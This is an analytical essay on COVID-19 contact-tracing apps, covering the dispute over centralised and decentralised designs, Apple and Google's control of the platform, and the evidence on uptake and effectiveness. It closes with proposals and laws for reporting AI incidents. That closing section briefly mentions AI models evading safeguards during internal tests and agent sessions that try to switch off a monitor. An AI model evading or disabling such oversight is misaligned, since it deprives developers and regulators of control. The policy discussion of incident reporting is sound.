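In response to fears of re-identification, Levy argued that the British server would hold too little data to identify anyone. It would store only a lasting pseudonym for each phone, the records of encounters, and a postal district covering several thousand properties. According to Digital Health's *Privacy risks of contact-tracing app exist 'in theory', cyber expert says* (2020), he added that identifying people would require changes to the app and a lot of other data, "which the NHS does not allow".

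That reassurance depended on a rule that the custodian could change. Levy wrote in his paper that the risk would grow as the operator added data, and he anticipated a link to test results. Salathé told Quartz that surveillance systems grow this way without a master plan, as different people each suggest adding something. The critics had the better argument on function creep, and Levy had the better one on false reports. Neither side answered the other's main point, since a server that is good at spotting invented encounters also has to see the real ones.

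### Germany, France and Britain decide

On Wednesday 22 April the German health ministry published plans for a centralised app based on PEPP-PT's software, and the government still backed them on Friday. That day the Chaos Computer Club (an association of hackers) and five other groups wrote to the health minister, Jens Spahn. The Chaos Computer Club's *Offener Brief* (2020) argued that weak privacy would erode trust in the app, and that an app was bound to fail without the cooperation of Apple and Google, which covered nearly the whole market. On Sunday 26 April, Spahn and Helge Braun, the chancellor's chief of staff, announced that the app would be "strongly decentralised".

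Officials gave different reasons for the change. The Local's *Germany switches to Google and Apple on virus tracing app* (2020) quotes a statement in which Spahn and Braun said they wanted an app that the public and civil society would strongly accept. A senior government source told Busvine and Rinke that Apple had refused to change the iPhone's settings and left Germany no alternative. Another official told Scott and colleagues that the quarrel among experts had "killed the credibility and trustworthiness of the technology", and several others told them the choice was pragmatic. All but the ministers spoke anonymously, and an official might well prefer to blame Apple rather than admit losing an argument, or the reverse.

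Fraunhofer, the research organisation behind part of the centralised work, accepted the decision the same day. Fraunhofer's *Neues Tracing-App-Modell sichert Datenschutz, Qualität und epidemiologisch relevante Bewertung* (2020) describes a separate component that would still give health researchers some data, by letting users choose to send it to the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. The warning system itself would keep contacts on the phone.

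Ireland and Italy soon made similar moves. Apps of the two types could not exchange warnings, so Germany's choice gave its neighbours a practical reason to choose the same design.

The French government did not adopt the companies' system. On 20 April its digital minister, Cédric O, asked the companies to find a way around the restrictions, and they refused. *France accuses Apple of refusing help with 'StopCovid' app* (Kar-Gupta and Rose, 2020) reports that on 5 May he complained on television that Apple could have made the French app, StopCovid, work better but had not wished to. The French government's *Projet STOPCOVID* (2020), a press dossier of 21 May, gives two reasons for rejecting the companies' system. The first is Sportisse's objection that diagnoses would travel to every phone, even if encrypted. The second is sovereignty. The dossier argues that protecting the health of the French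 is a task for the state alone, so no private company should define the algorithm or decide which statistics the health authority can see. The dossier also calls the app anonymous, though a footnote explains that the data are pseudonymised.

The French data protection regulator found the plan lawful on 26 April, provided that the government met certain conditions and showed that the app was useful enough. StopCovid came out on 2 June. The government admitted that the app would not work fully while a phone was asleep, although Sportisse had written in April that cooperation with operating system makers on this point was essential.

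In Britain, Veale had emailed NHSX on the day of the companies' announcement to warn that its app would not work properly in the background. NHSX carried on and began a trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. By mid-May more than 65,000 people had downloaded the app. Christopher Weatherhead of the campaign group Privacy International, who helped test it, told Scott and colleagues that it stopped scanning as soon as the screen went off. By then officials had approved work on a backup app built on the companies' framework. In mid-June the government dropped the first app and adopted the framework.

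One reason Britain gave in and France did not may be that iPhones were more common in Britain. Kar-Gupta and Rose put Apple's share of the French market at 21.1%, while Quartz put its share of British smartphones at roughly half. Suppose app users own phones in these proportions and meet at random. If a centralised app misses only encounters between two locked iPhones, it loses about 4% of encounters in France (0.211²) and 25% in Britain (0.5²). If it misses every encounter involving a locked iPhone, the losses are about 38% and 75%. Such losses would have impaired the French app and could have made the British one close to useless.

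### Argument, trust and control of the platform

Apple's control of the iPhone is the best explanation for Britain's reversal. By June the privacy objections were two months old, and ministers had gone ahead despite them. The new evidence came from the trial, where the app could not run in the background on iPhones.

Germany's reversal is harder to explain. Apple's position had been known since 10 April, yet the government backed PEPP-PT for two more weeks and gave up only after the scientists' statement, the resignations and the open letter. The experts' opposition probably also made it much less awkward for Apple to refuse to help elected governments in a pandemic. If German experts had supported their government, Germany, France and Britain could have put pressure on Apple together. Instead, hundreds of cryptographers publicly applauded the companies, whose framework closely followed a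 design that some of those cryptographers had written.

The evidence on public trust is weaker. Both the scientists and the German ministers said that people would not install an app they distrusted, but in April 2020 this was a forecast, made before there were uptake figures. Hoang doubts that ordinary citizens cared about an app's architecture and calls the quarrel a false debate. He had backed the losing design, but he could still be right about the public.

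Some governments chose a decentralised design mainly on expert advice. The German groups held up Austria and Switzerland as examples. In Norway, the data protection authority forced the government to withdraw a centralised app after finding it disproportionate. But some countries ended up with decentralised apps without being persuaded by the case for them. As a precedent, the outcome shows that the design was practicable and had strong expert support, but not that most governments would have left the records on people's phones if they had been free to choose.

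### Two companies and public health policy

French ministers, who had a project to defend, were the loudest critics of the companies' role. Cédric O told Scott and colleagues that he did not want "the internal policy choices of any company" to constrain him on a matter of public health. Some supporters of the decentralised design shared his concern about the companies. One of them, the Dutch privacy researcher Jaap-Henk Hoepman, called the framework "a power grab". He wanted Apple and Google to open up Bluetooth so that others could build the whole system inside an app, on their own terms. Sharon told The Correspondent that governments were coming to depend on such companies for essential public goods.

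The companies' rules also affected choices that had little to do with central servers. North Dakota had launched its Care19 app three days before the announcement, and the app's developers wanted to combine location data with Bluetooth. The companies' representatives told them that the ban on location data had come from the highest level and would not change, so the state planned two apps, one for each function. In May, five European governments signed an open letter asking technology companies for more flexibility.

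Senior engineers on the project replied that governments, not the companies, decided which approach to use. This was true only in a narrow sense, because France could publish an app using its own approach, but the app worked badly. Michele Loi, who studies data ethics at the University of Zurich, gave a better answer. He pointed to the San Bernardino case, in which Apple refused to help American investigators break into an attacker's iPhone, and argued that large companies can act as a check on governments. He thought this far from ideal, but asked whether people would want governments, even elected ones, to decide alone what phones record.

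Sébastien Soriano, then head of the French telecoms regulator, accepted that Apple might be right about the risks of a centralised app. He objected that Apple could declare one solution more protective than another and no one could contest it, since there was "no process for independent judges or authorities to decide". This objection stands despite Loi's argument, because a check on government can itself be reviewed. Hoang believes that the European Union's laws on digital markets and digital services, both adopted in 2022, have partly restored the balance by giving public authorities more power over companies like Apple.

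## 2020 to 2023: what the apps did in use

Critics of central servers had predicted function creep, and Singapore provided an example within a year of launching its app. In January 2021 a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Tan (2021) replied for the home affairs ministry in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* notes that the same power covered SafeEntry, the national check-in system for public places, and a tracing device for migrant workers.

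Several ministers had promised since at least mid-2020 that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition member recalled that the minister responsible, Vivian Balakrishnan, had told parliament he forgot about the code when he gave his assurance. The Smart Nation and Digital Government Office admitted the error on 8 January in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) and announced a law limiting police use to seven categories of serious offence. Parliament passed it in February. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted all the personal tracing data by 1 February 2024, except for TraceTogether data from a May 2020 murder case. The police will keep that data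 indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

In Singapore, the police already had a general power to demand records, and it covered contact-tracing data once the data was on the server. Salathé had expected surveillance systems to grow as people suggested additions, but this use required no addition. Although the new law narrowed the police's power, it also confirmed that they could sometimes use data people had given for another purpose.

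Troncoso and colleagues cite two cases as warnings, but neither involved an app's server. The contact data that German police used in the summer of 2020 came from restaurants' paper guest lists. The data stolen in the Netherlands came from the testing and manual contact-tracing programme's computer systems, while the Dutch app used the Apple and Google framework and held no such data. Both cases suggest that people will want contact records for other purposes, but either could have happened whichever app the country chose.

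Norway's first app, Smittestopp, was centralised and sent location data as well as Bluetooth contacts to its server. In June 2020 the data protection authority moved to ban the app, though not in response to any known misuse. The public health institute then stopped collecting data and deleted what it held.

The decentralised framework also had a leak. In April 2021 the privacy research firm AppCensus reported that Android phones were writing the codes they sent and received into the system log, which some preinstalled apps could read. Anyone who collected those logs could have compared them with the published keys and worked out who had tested positive. The report did not identify any actual theft of data, and Google issued a fix. The fault lay in how Android handled the codes, not in the protocol, whose designers had assumed that the codes would stay where the framework stored them. Vaudenay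 had said that nobody could detect the hotel receivers and hidden sensors he feared, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody had used them.

### Trust and uptake

The scientists' joint statement had also predicted that people would avoid an app they saw as surveillance. Uptake did not follow the privacy of the design. Masel, Petrie and colleagues (2023), in *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2*, put it at about 34% of the population in Germany, 28% in England and Wales, 19% in Switzerland and 8% in Canada, all with decentralised apps. In Singapore it passed 90%. (Their team included people who had worked on the Singaporean and Indian apps, and others who had proposed changes that Apple rejected.)

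Masel and colleagues attribute the high uptake in Singapore to people's trust in their government. But the app, or a token that did the same job, also became the only way to check in to many public places, and Chow, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore*, think this requirement probably explains the uptake. People who needed the app to enter a shopping centre could not easily delete it in protest, so we can't tell from the uptake figures how many of them were put off by the police's access to the data.

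Convenience mattered in Europe too. The British app let people leave their details at a venue by scanning a code, and its active users rose to 18 million in July 2021 after the government required people to leave their details at some venues. Germany's app delivered test results and later stored vaccination certificates.

Privacy worries still discouraged people from using decentralised apps, which surprised Troncoso and colleagues because they had worked hard to minimise data. They concluded that only experts understood the protections and that the public dispute of 2020 may have added to the confusion. Hoang was therefore probably right that most people did not choose between architectures, but wrong if he meant that they did not care about privacy.

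### Evidence from Britain and Switzerland

The best evidence that any of these apps prevented infections comes from England and Wales. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, studied the decentralised app from its launch on 24 September 2020 to the end of December. About 16.5 million people used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. About 6% of the people warned later reported a positive test, similar to the 6.9% among close contacts found by human tracers.

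The first estimate comes from a model based on the number of warnings, the share of recipients who were infected, how early the warnings came, how well people kept to quarantine and how many later cases each infection would have caused. It produced an estimate of 284,000 cases averted, with a range from 108,000 to 450,000. Since 6% of 1.7 million is about 102,000, the central estimate amounts to nearly three prevented cases for each infected person who received a warning, including cases further down the chain of infection.

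The effect of quarantine was the weakest input to Wymant and colleagues' estimate. They assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of transmissions. In one set of British surveys, only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while other surveys put adherence above 80%.

Their second estimate avoids that assumption by comparing neighbouring local authorities with different levels of uptake. Richer and more rural areas used the app more. Later uptake was also associated with case numbers from before the launch, which the app could not have caused. They therefore compared only neighbours that had similar case numbers before the launch, which removed that association. This method gave an estimate of 594,000 cases averted (range 317,000 to 914,000). England and Wales recorded about 1.9 million cases in the period, so the two estimates imply that the app prevented 13%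 or 24% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

People in areas with high uptake may also have become more careful in other ways during the autumn, which would inflate the second figure. An update on 29 October makes this less likely to explain all of the effect. It changed the app's risk settings, and each reported case then led to 2.9 times as many warnings. The estimated effect grew by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. The model's estimate was bound to grow because warnings are one of its inputs. But the estimate from comparing neighbouring areas also grew, and it does not use the number of warnings.

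Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the model to the app's whole first year. They estimated that its warnings averted about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000). They could not repeat the comparison between neighbouring areas, because people travelled more once restrictions eased and immunity varied from place to place. The larger total therefore rests on the model alone, which assumes that a warning led people to cut their risky contacts by 60% before the Delta variant and by 40% afterwards. Several researchers on both studies had also written the 2020 model used to make the case for such apps.

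*Early evidence of effectiveness of digital contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2 in Switzerland* (Salathé, Althaus and colleagues, 2020) addressed the narrower question of whether the app found infected people at all. It covered the seven weeks from 23 July 2020, during which Switzerland had 12,456 confirmed cases. Health workers issued 2,447 upload codes, and patients entered 1,645 of them. On the test registration forms, 41 people with positive results gave the app as their reason for testing. The reason was blank on many forms, so the team estimated the true number at 65.

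They wanted to know how many infected contacts the app would find per patient if every contact had it. Their formula is

ε = n / (c × μ)

where n is the 65 infected people whom the app had led to a test, c is the 1,645 codes entered, and μ is the probability that a patient's contact also used the app. With μ at 16.7%, the average uptake in the population, ε is 0.24. That resembles human tracing in Taiwan (0.23) and is lower than in South Korea (0.38). But app users tend to know other app users, and in a group of contacts followed in Zurich 71% had the app. With that value ε falls to 0.06.

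Before any adjustment, the count is 65 infected people found for 1,645 patients who sent a warning, or about four per hundred. This rate is probably too low, because some recipients will have isolated without a test or given their symptoms as the reason for testing. Salathé and colleagues, who included several of DP-3T's designers, described the result as a proof of principle.

Later Swiss data are less encouraging. Daniore, Nittas and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of the Swiss Digital Contact-Tracing App*, found that 19% of the warned users who took a test in the Alpha wave of early 2021 were positive, against 6% of all tests in the country. In the Omicron wave of early 2022, the figures were 41% and 42%. The survey included only 37 tested users in the first wave and 27 in the last, but the pattern is plausible because a warning adds little information when the virus is widespread.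 Kendall and colleagues found something similar in Britain, where the odds of a positive test for a recently warned user were 77 times those of other users in May 2021 and 2.4 times at their lowest.

### Three centralised apps

Bloomberg's *France’s Virus App Has a Slow Start, With Just 14 Notifications* reported that three weeks after its launch, France's StopCovid had 1.9 million downloads, but only 68 users had declared a positive test and the app had sent only 14 warnings. According to a government report carried by Vie publique, declarations had risen sixtyfold by the autumn, with almost no change in the number of users, and the app was then sending as many warnings in a day as it had in its first two months. This growth came from the worsening epidemic. France later shifted its app's focus towards recording visits to venues.

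Australia evaluated its centralised app, COVIDSafe, much more closely. *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers* (Vogt, Haire and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of all 619 cases among people over 12 in New South Wales between May and November 2020, including interviews with the tracers. Information Age's *What did the 10m COVIDSafe app actually achieve* reports that only 137 of the patients used the app and that it detected 205 contacts. Of these, 79 met the definition of a close contact, and the tracers had to sort them from the rest. The *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* of such systems in the Western Pacific reports that the app found only 17 close contacts whom the tracers had missed, or 0.07% of those recorded.

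New South Wales had few cases and enough tracers to interview everyone, so an app had little left to find. COVIDSafe also used ordinary Bluetooth access and had the same trouble on locked iPhones as the first British app. Its failure is therefore poor evidence about central servers themselves.

Singapore's app faced the iPhone problem too, but nearby Android phones could help iPhones register each other, and many residents carried tokens. Chow and colleagues examined the period from August 2021 to February 2022. Among 466,849 reported cases, 93.3% had a registered device. Automatic warnings reached contacts 18.3 hours after the system recorded a case, compared with 28.1 hours when human tracers used the same data. Of the people who received an automatic warning, 3.6% later tested positive, compared with 12.5% of those whom tracers put in quarantine.

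These percentages cannot be used to rank the Singaporean and British apps, because Singapore counted only contacts of 60 minutes or more, most of its people were vaccinated, and the law there required anyone who received an automatic warning to test negative before leaving home. *Digital contact tracing in Aotearoa New Zealand* makes the same point about comparisons between countries in general, because their other health measures differed so much.

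### Missing statistics

Swiss officials could not know how many warnings their app had sent, because each warning appeared only on the recipient's phone. Salathé and colleagues had to gather evidence from test forms, surveys and 1,695 calls to a hotline. In 2022, Troncoso and colleagues acknowledged that strong privacy had prevented the apps from quickly collecting statistics to demonstrate their value. Canadian data were also incomplete, so Sun, Shaw and colleagues combined server data with a range of plausible values for what they could not measure (*The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, 2022).

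The British app shows that this was partly a choice. It used the same framework, but each phone sent a daily packet of anonymous data, including whether it had recently shown a warning and whether its user had reported a positive test. Apple, Google and the British data protection regulator approved the arrangement. The researchers still could not tell one person who reported positive tests on two days from two people who each reported one, and they had hardly any data on whether people followed the advice.

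Apple and Google later offered a more private method to US states, which they described in 2021 in a white paper on *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics*. Suppose a phone reports 1 if it has shown a warning and 0 if it has not. Ben's phone has to report a 1. It picks a random number below 100, say 37, and sends 37 to one server and 64 to another. The two add up to 101, which leaves 1 after division by 100. Either number alone looks random, so neither server learns Ben's answer. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all phones, and only the two totals are then combined, which gives the number of phones that showed a warning. (The real system uses a far larger number than 100.)

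Each phone also sent a proof that its hidden answer was valid, so that nobody could distort the total by reporting a thousand warnings. Phones sometimes sent a false answer at random, so a leaked answer would not be conclusive, and they did so at a known rate that analysts could correct for. The non-profit Internet Security Research Group ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other, and the two would have had to collude to read an individual report. The system removed much of the conflict between privacy and statistics, but it arrived about a year after the framework and could count only what its designers had chosen in advance.

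A central server did not guarantee good statistics either. In May 2026 a Singaporean member of parliament asked how many cases TraceTogether had found that ordinary tracing would have missed. The Ministry of Health replied in *Assessing TraceTogether's Contribution to COVID-19 Contact Tracing* (2026): "We no longer have detailed data on the TraceTogether Programme". The government had deleted the records when it closed the programme, as the 2021 law required for personal data. The ministry could give only the cost, about 180 million Singapore dollars, and an estimate that officials had issued about 600,000 quarantine orders, with the app supplementing ordinary tracing. Deleting the records protected people from further police use of their data but also made a full evaluation impossible. The government could have avoided most of this loss by keeping anonymous totals.

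### Limits set by the framework

The main reason for having an app was speed, but the framework sometimes delayed warnings. Its first version did not let apps add up a person's exposure over a day. Epidemiologists in Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Estonia wanted daily totals, so those countries' apps had to make several separate queries, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours. Version 1.6 fixed this. Early on, phones also could not release a day's key until the day was over. If a patient was still infectious when she reported her test, her app had to make a second upload the next day, which it did without asking her again. Owners of older iPhones, such as the iPhone 6, waited six months for the framework to support their phones.

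The framework also withheld the hour of exposure from users. Ben learned only the day, although his phone had recorded the hour. Masel and colleagues object that the hour would have helped people judge their own risk, since they might remember an open window or a mask. But it would also have helped Ben guess that the patient was Ana. They propose asking the patient's permission to share the hour, which seems fair, but the companies did not offer that option.

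In April 2021 the companies refused an update to the British app. It would have let users who tested positive upload the list of venues where they had checked in, so that the health service could warn other visitors. New Zealand's app already had this function and had to change it. Masel and colleagues report that the companies would let a patient read the list aloud to a tracer over the phone but not press a button to send it. The companies did permit a German check-in system that never linked visits to names, but most German states legally required venues to collect names, so few places could rely on it.

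The British upload was voluntary, so the refusal overrode the patient's wishes as well as the government's. The companies could reply that a list of venues records someone's movements and that their rules had banned collecting location data from the start. The practical loss is hard to measure. Officials had made little use of the venue system before then, issuing alerts for only 226 events by 20 January 2021.

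### Would a central server have worked better?

The philosophers Lucie White and Philippe van Basshuysen argued in *Without a trace* (2021) that the apps had disappointed because most countries chose designs that could not warn people quickly without raising too many false alarms. Modelling suggested that an app could warn people quickly and avoid excessive false alarms if it kept some pseudonymised data on a central server. They accused privacy advocates of dwelling on the risks of central storage while neglecting the harm from ineffective tracing and the privacy risks of decentralised apps.

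India's experience gives this some support. Masel and colleagues report that the country's app, Aarogya Setu, followed chains of contacts beyond the first link and used the results to decide who should get scarce tests. More than 40% of the people it rated at highest risk tested positive. A central server can also link patients to each other and help tracers find the event where they caught the virus. The Apple and Google framework could not do this. James Petrie, one of Masel's co-authors, proposed letting users who received a warning and then tested positive share the key that had triggered it, but Apple rejected the idea.

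*Hansel and Gretel and the Virus* gives a simpler reason to prefer some central matching. A decentralised system relies on the people it warns to contact the health authorities. In Switzerland, only 23% to 28% of warned users called the hotline or completed its web form within 48 hours of the exposure date. Singapore could send legally binding notices because it knew who the contacts were. Some of the extra effect of a central server would therefore have come from compulsion rather than better information.

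Other evidence counts against White and van Basshuysen. The British authorities nearly tripled the number of warnings per case by updating a decentralised app, although Sportisse had argued that a health authority needed a central server to control the risk formula. The app with the strongest evidence of benefit was decentralised. In many countries, the largest losses came at the step where an infected user has to send something before anyone can receive a warning, which both designs require.

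| App and period | Design | Share of infected users who sent their data |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, January to June 2021 | Decentralised | 41% |
| Switzerland, August to December 2021 | Decentralised | 18% |
| Switzerland, January to March 2022 | Decentralised | 21% |
| England and Wales, September 2020 to September 2021 | Decentralised | 40% to 55% |
| Singapore, August 2021 to February 2022 | Centralised | 52% |

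The studies count infected users slightly differently. Daniore and colleagues estimated the number in Switzerland from the app's share of the population, Kendall and colleagues counted users who agreed to tracing after a positive test, and Chow and colleagues counted patients with a registered device. Still, about half of Singapore's infected users did not upload their contacts, despite a central server and near-universal uptake. Chow and colleagues suggest this was because people were tired of the pandemic and because officials phoned fewer infected users to encourage an upload as cases rose.

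Masel and colleagues explain why one weak step matters so much. The app prevents a transmission only if six conditions hold: the infected person has the app, the contact has it, it detects their meeting, the infected person gets a prompt diagnosis, that person triggers the warning, and the contact acts on it. If each condition holds 80% of the time, the app prevents 26% of transmissions (0.8⁶). At 40% each, it prevents 0.4%.

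Troncoso and colleagues found that in most countries the two least reliable steps were the ones that needed people to intervene: giving patients an upload code and putting warned users in touch with the health system. Many health authorities had tracers read the code out over the phone, and the tracers were overwhelmed when cases were highest. In Switzerland, patients entered 64% of the codes issued in the Alpha wave but only 27% in the Omicron wave. Estonia connected its app to national health records instead of using codes, but some patients had no way to pass the strict identity check.

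Changes to this step helped, even though the protocol stayed the same. When Washington State began sending codes by text message instead of phone call, codes claimed rose from 1.8% of cases to 9.6%. Germany connected its app to more than ten thousand test providers and let people consent when they were tested, so a positive result could trigger the warnings automatically.

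## 2018 to mid-2026: proposals and laws on who receives AI records

Swiss officials struggled to count their app's warnings because no central record of them existed. When AI systems fail, developers and deployers usually hold detailed records of what went wrong, but outsiders who study the failures see little beyond what reaches the press.

### Collections built from the news

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Companies were repeating one another's mistakes, and AI lacked the kind of shared failure records that aviation and nuclear power had. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls hoping that companies and governments would build their own collections and share them. Eight years later, this had not happened as he had hoped.

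The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection. A machine learning model compiles it from news reports, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) thought that the incidents both collections gather from the media were probably a small fraction of all incidents.

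The missing incidents probably include most near misses inside companies. If a model evades a safeguard during an internal test and an engineer stops it, nobody outside the company is harmed and no journalist hears a complaint.

McGregor blames the companies' silence on liability. A person suing for damages has to establish harm, and a court can order a company to hand over its incident records, which document harm. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar lawsuits pending. McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That might persuade more companies to study their failures, but a record kept with that aim is little use to the person harmed.

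American federal law does little to change this. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by a model. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to make it public if no data leaked and no one suffered a loss.

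### A government hub, a federation and an industry pool

Croxton and colleagues, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed that Congress create a national hub for voluntary incident reports, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already ran a database of software vulnerabilities. NIST writes standards and does not enforce rules, so a company could report a fault without admitting it to a regulator. Anyone could report actual or plausible harm, and could withhold their name from everyone except the hub's staff. Only government agencies would see sensitive technical details. Companies that let the hub circulate redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to the rest of the data. The estimated cost was $10 million to $25 million a year.

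Croxton and colleagues also expected the hub's staff to share incidents with the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission where relevant. They wanted steps to limit retribution against companies that had come forward, but did not specify any. Sharing incidents this way weakens the proposal, because NIST's lack of enforcement powers is little reassurance to a company if NIST can pass the company's report to prosecutors. In Singapore, police sought contact-tracing data for a murder investigation, although the health authority had collected it to trace infections.

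The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wanted a similar role for the UK's technology ministry. In *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane argued that existing regulators would collect some reports but probably miss the new kinds of harm that the most advanced models cause. News outlets had recorded more than 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, and he thought the government should not have to learn of such harms from the news. As one of the first steps, he proposed that the government report failures in its own use of AI in public services. This was sensible because ministers could start without any company's cooperation.

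CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed a "federated" system in 2024. The word is ambiguous, as "decentralised" was in 2020. McGregor uses it for many independent collectors who choose to share their data. CSET uses it for a framework that a single government body prescribes, with minimum requirements that agencies and private organisations then adapt. Under CSET's plan, many bodies would store the reports, but one would control the rules. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that could not be compared, so it wanted mandatory reports for some incidents, voluntary reports for others, and a simple way for members of the public to report.

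CSET also called for an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents, as accident boards do in transport. Its investigators would need the raw evidence, which is much more than the summaries that can be enough for a database.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share three categories of information: weaknesses that let someone bypass a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes.

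The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for keeping information sharing between companies separate from reports to government. Sharing is continuous, mutual and voluntary, while reporting is one-way, usually compulsory and triggered by a particular event. If telling a competitor about a weakness also created a duty to report it to a regulator, companies would share less with each other. The Forum would also have companies share near misses voluntarily, because a large number of minor reports to government could hide the serious ones.

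The pool makes sense where speed matters. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a trick for bypassing one model's safeguards often works on others, so the makers of similar models need to hear of it before attackers do. But the members decide what goes into the pool and who can read it. The Forum says the first year led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures or examples. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in late 2025 that the details of the scheme's use were unclear. If near misses went only to the pool, regulators would depend on the companies to tell them about the events most likely to justify new rules.

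### NASA and the pilots

Croxton et al. and Bommasani et al. both point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American air safety regulator. The system was created after a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington in December 1974 and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

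The FAA began collecting safety reports itself in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over as a neutral recipient in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it and may call the reporter with questions. They remove details that identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the reporter's name, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

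The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The promise does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

NASA protects people by not keeping information that others might demand, just as a phone does when it deletes its old codes. Once NASA has returned a pilot's name, a court can't compel it to identify the pilot. The drawback is that nobody can go back to the pilot with further questions.

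An AI version would face two difficulties. A pilot can describe a near miss from memory, and the account is useful by itself. An engineer at an AI company could also describe an incident from memory, but the employer would still hold the evidence needed to check or explain it. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because the United States has many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies training the most advanced models. A technical account without names might still reveal which company it came from.

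Confidentiality does not guarantee that people will report. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance even where reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is compulsory. They conclude that reporting works better when the reporter and the recipient both want to reduce the risk, or when the reporter gets some legal protection in return. Companies and governments probably both want to prevent the theft of AI models. Companies have less reason to report voluntarily that a chatbot harmed a customer, so McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents.

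### Sending the question to the data

All these proposals send reports to a recipient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system called Sentinel that instead leaves records with the health insurers and care providers that already hold them. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to find a way to monitor medicines in use, with access to data on 100 million patients by 2012. A central database of that size would have been an obvious target for thieves and other agencies.

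These partners first convert their records into a common format. When the FDA wants to know, for example, whether people taking a new drug have more strokes than people taking an older one, a coordinating centre writes a program and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall, checks the output, and sends back a summary, usually counts. The centre then combines the summaries. If a result looks worrying, investigators can ask for a limited number of medical charts to confirm the diagnoses.

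A regulator could use the same method to ask AI developers how many agent sessions in the past month involved an attempt to switch off a monitor. Each developer would run the query and return only a number, so customers' conversations would stay with the developer. The developers would first need a common format. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification of AI incidents, and the public databases use several different ones.

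The more serious obstacle is that an AI developer would be answering questions about its own product from records that only it could see. Sentinel's partners have no particular reason to hide a drug's side effects, because insurers pay to treat the strokes and the manufacturer, which does have a motive, does not run the query. With AI, the regulator would need some way to check that the developer had run the right program on complete data. Technical methods for this, including secure enclaves and mathematical proofs, were under development by 2026.

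### Two duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act imposes separate reporting duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure, and on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

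The duty for these models has applied since 2 August 2025. The developer must document serious incidents and report relevant information about them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets out the details. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Updates are due every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that. The developer must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the root cause and the corrective action, and keep related documents for at least five years. The code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model.

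Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's own duty still applies to it. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found none. The companies may have had unpublished ones, since OpenAI told the institute it had formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that providers of high-risk systems will usually report to national authorities. Both duties use the Act's definition of a serious incident, which leaves out near misses. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the authority that receives a report must act within seven days, and national authorities must tell the Commission immediately. A deployer that cannot reach the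 provider, for instance because it gets no answer within 24 hours, takes on the provider's obligations.

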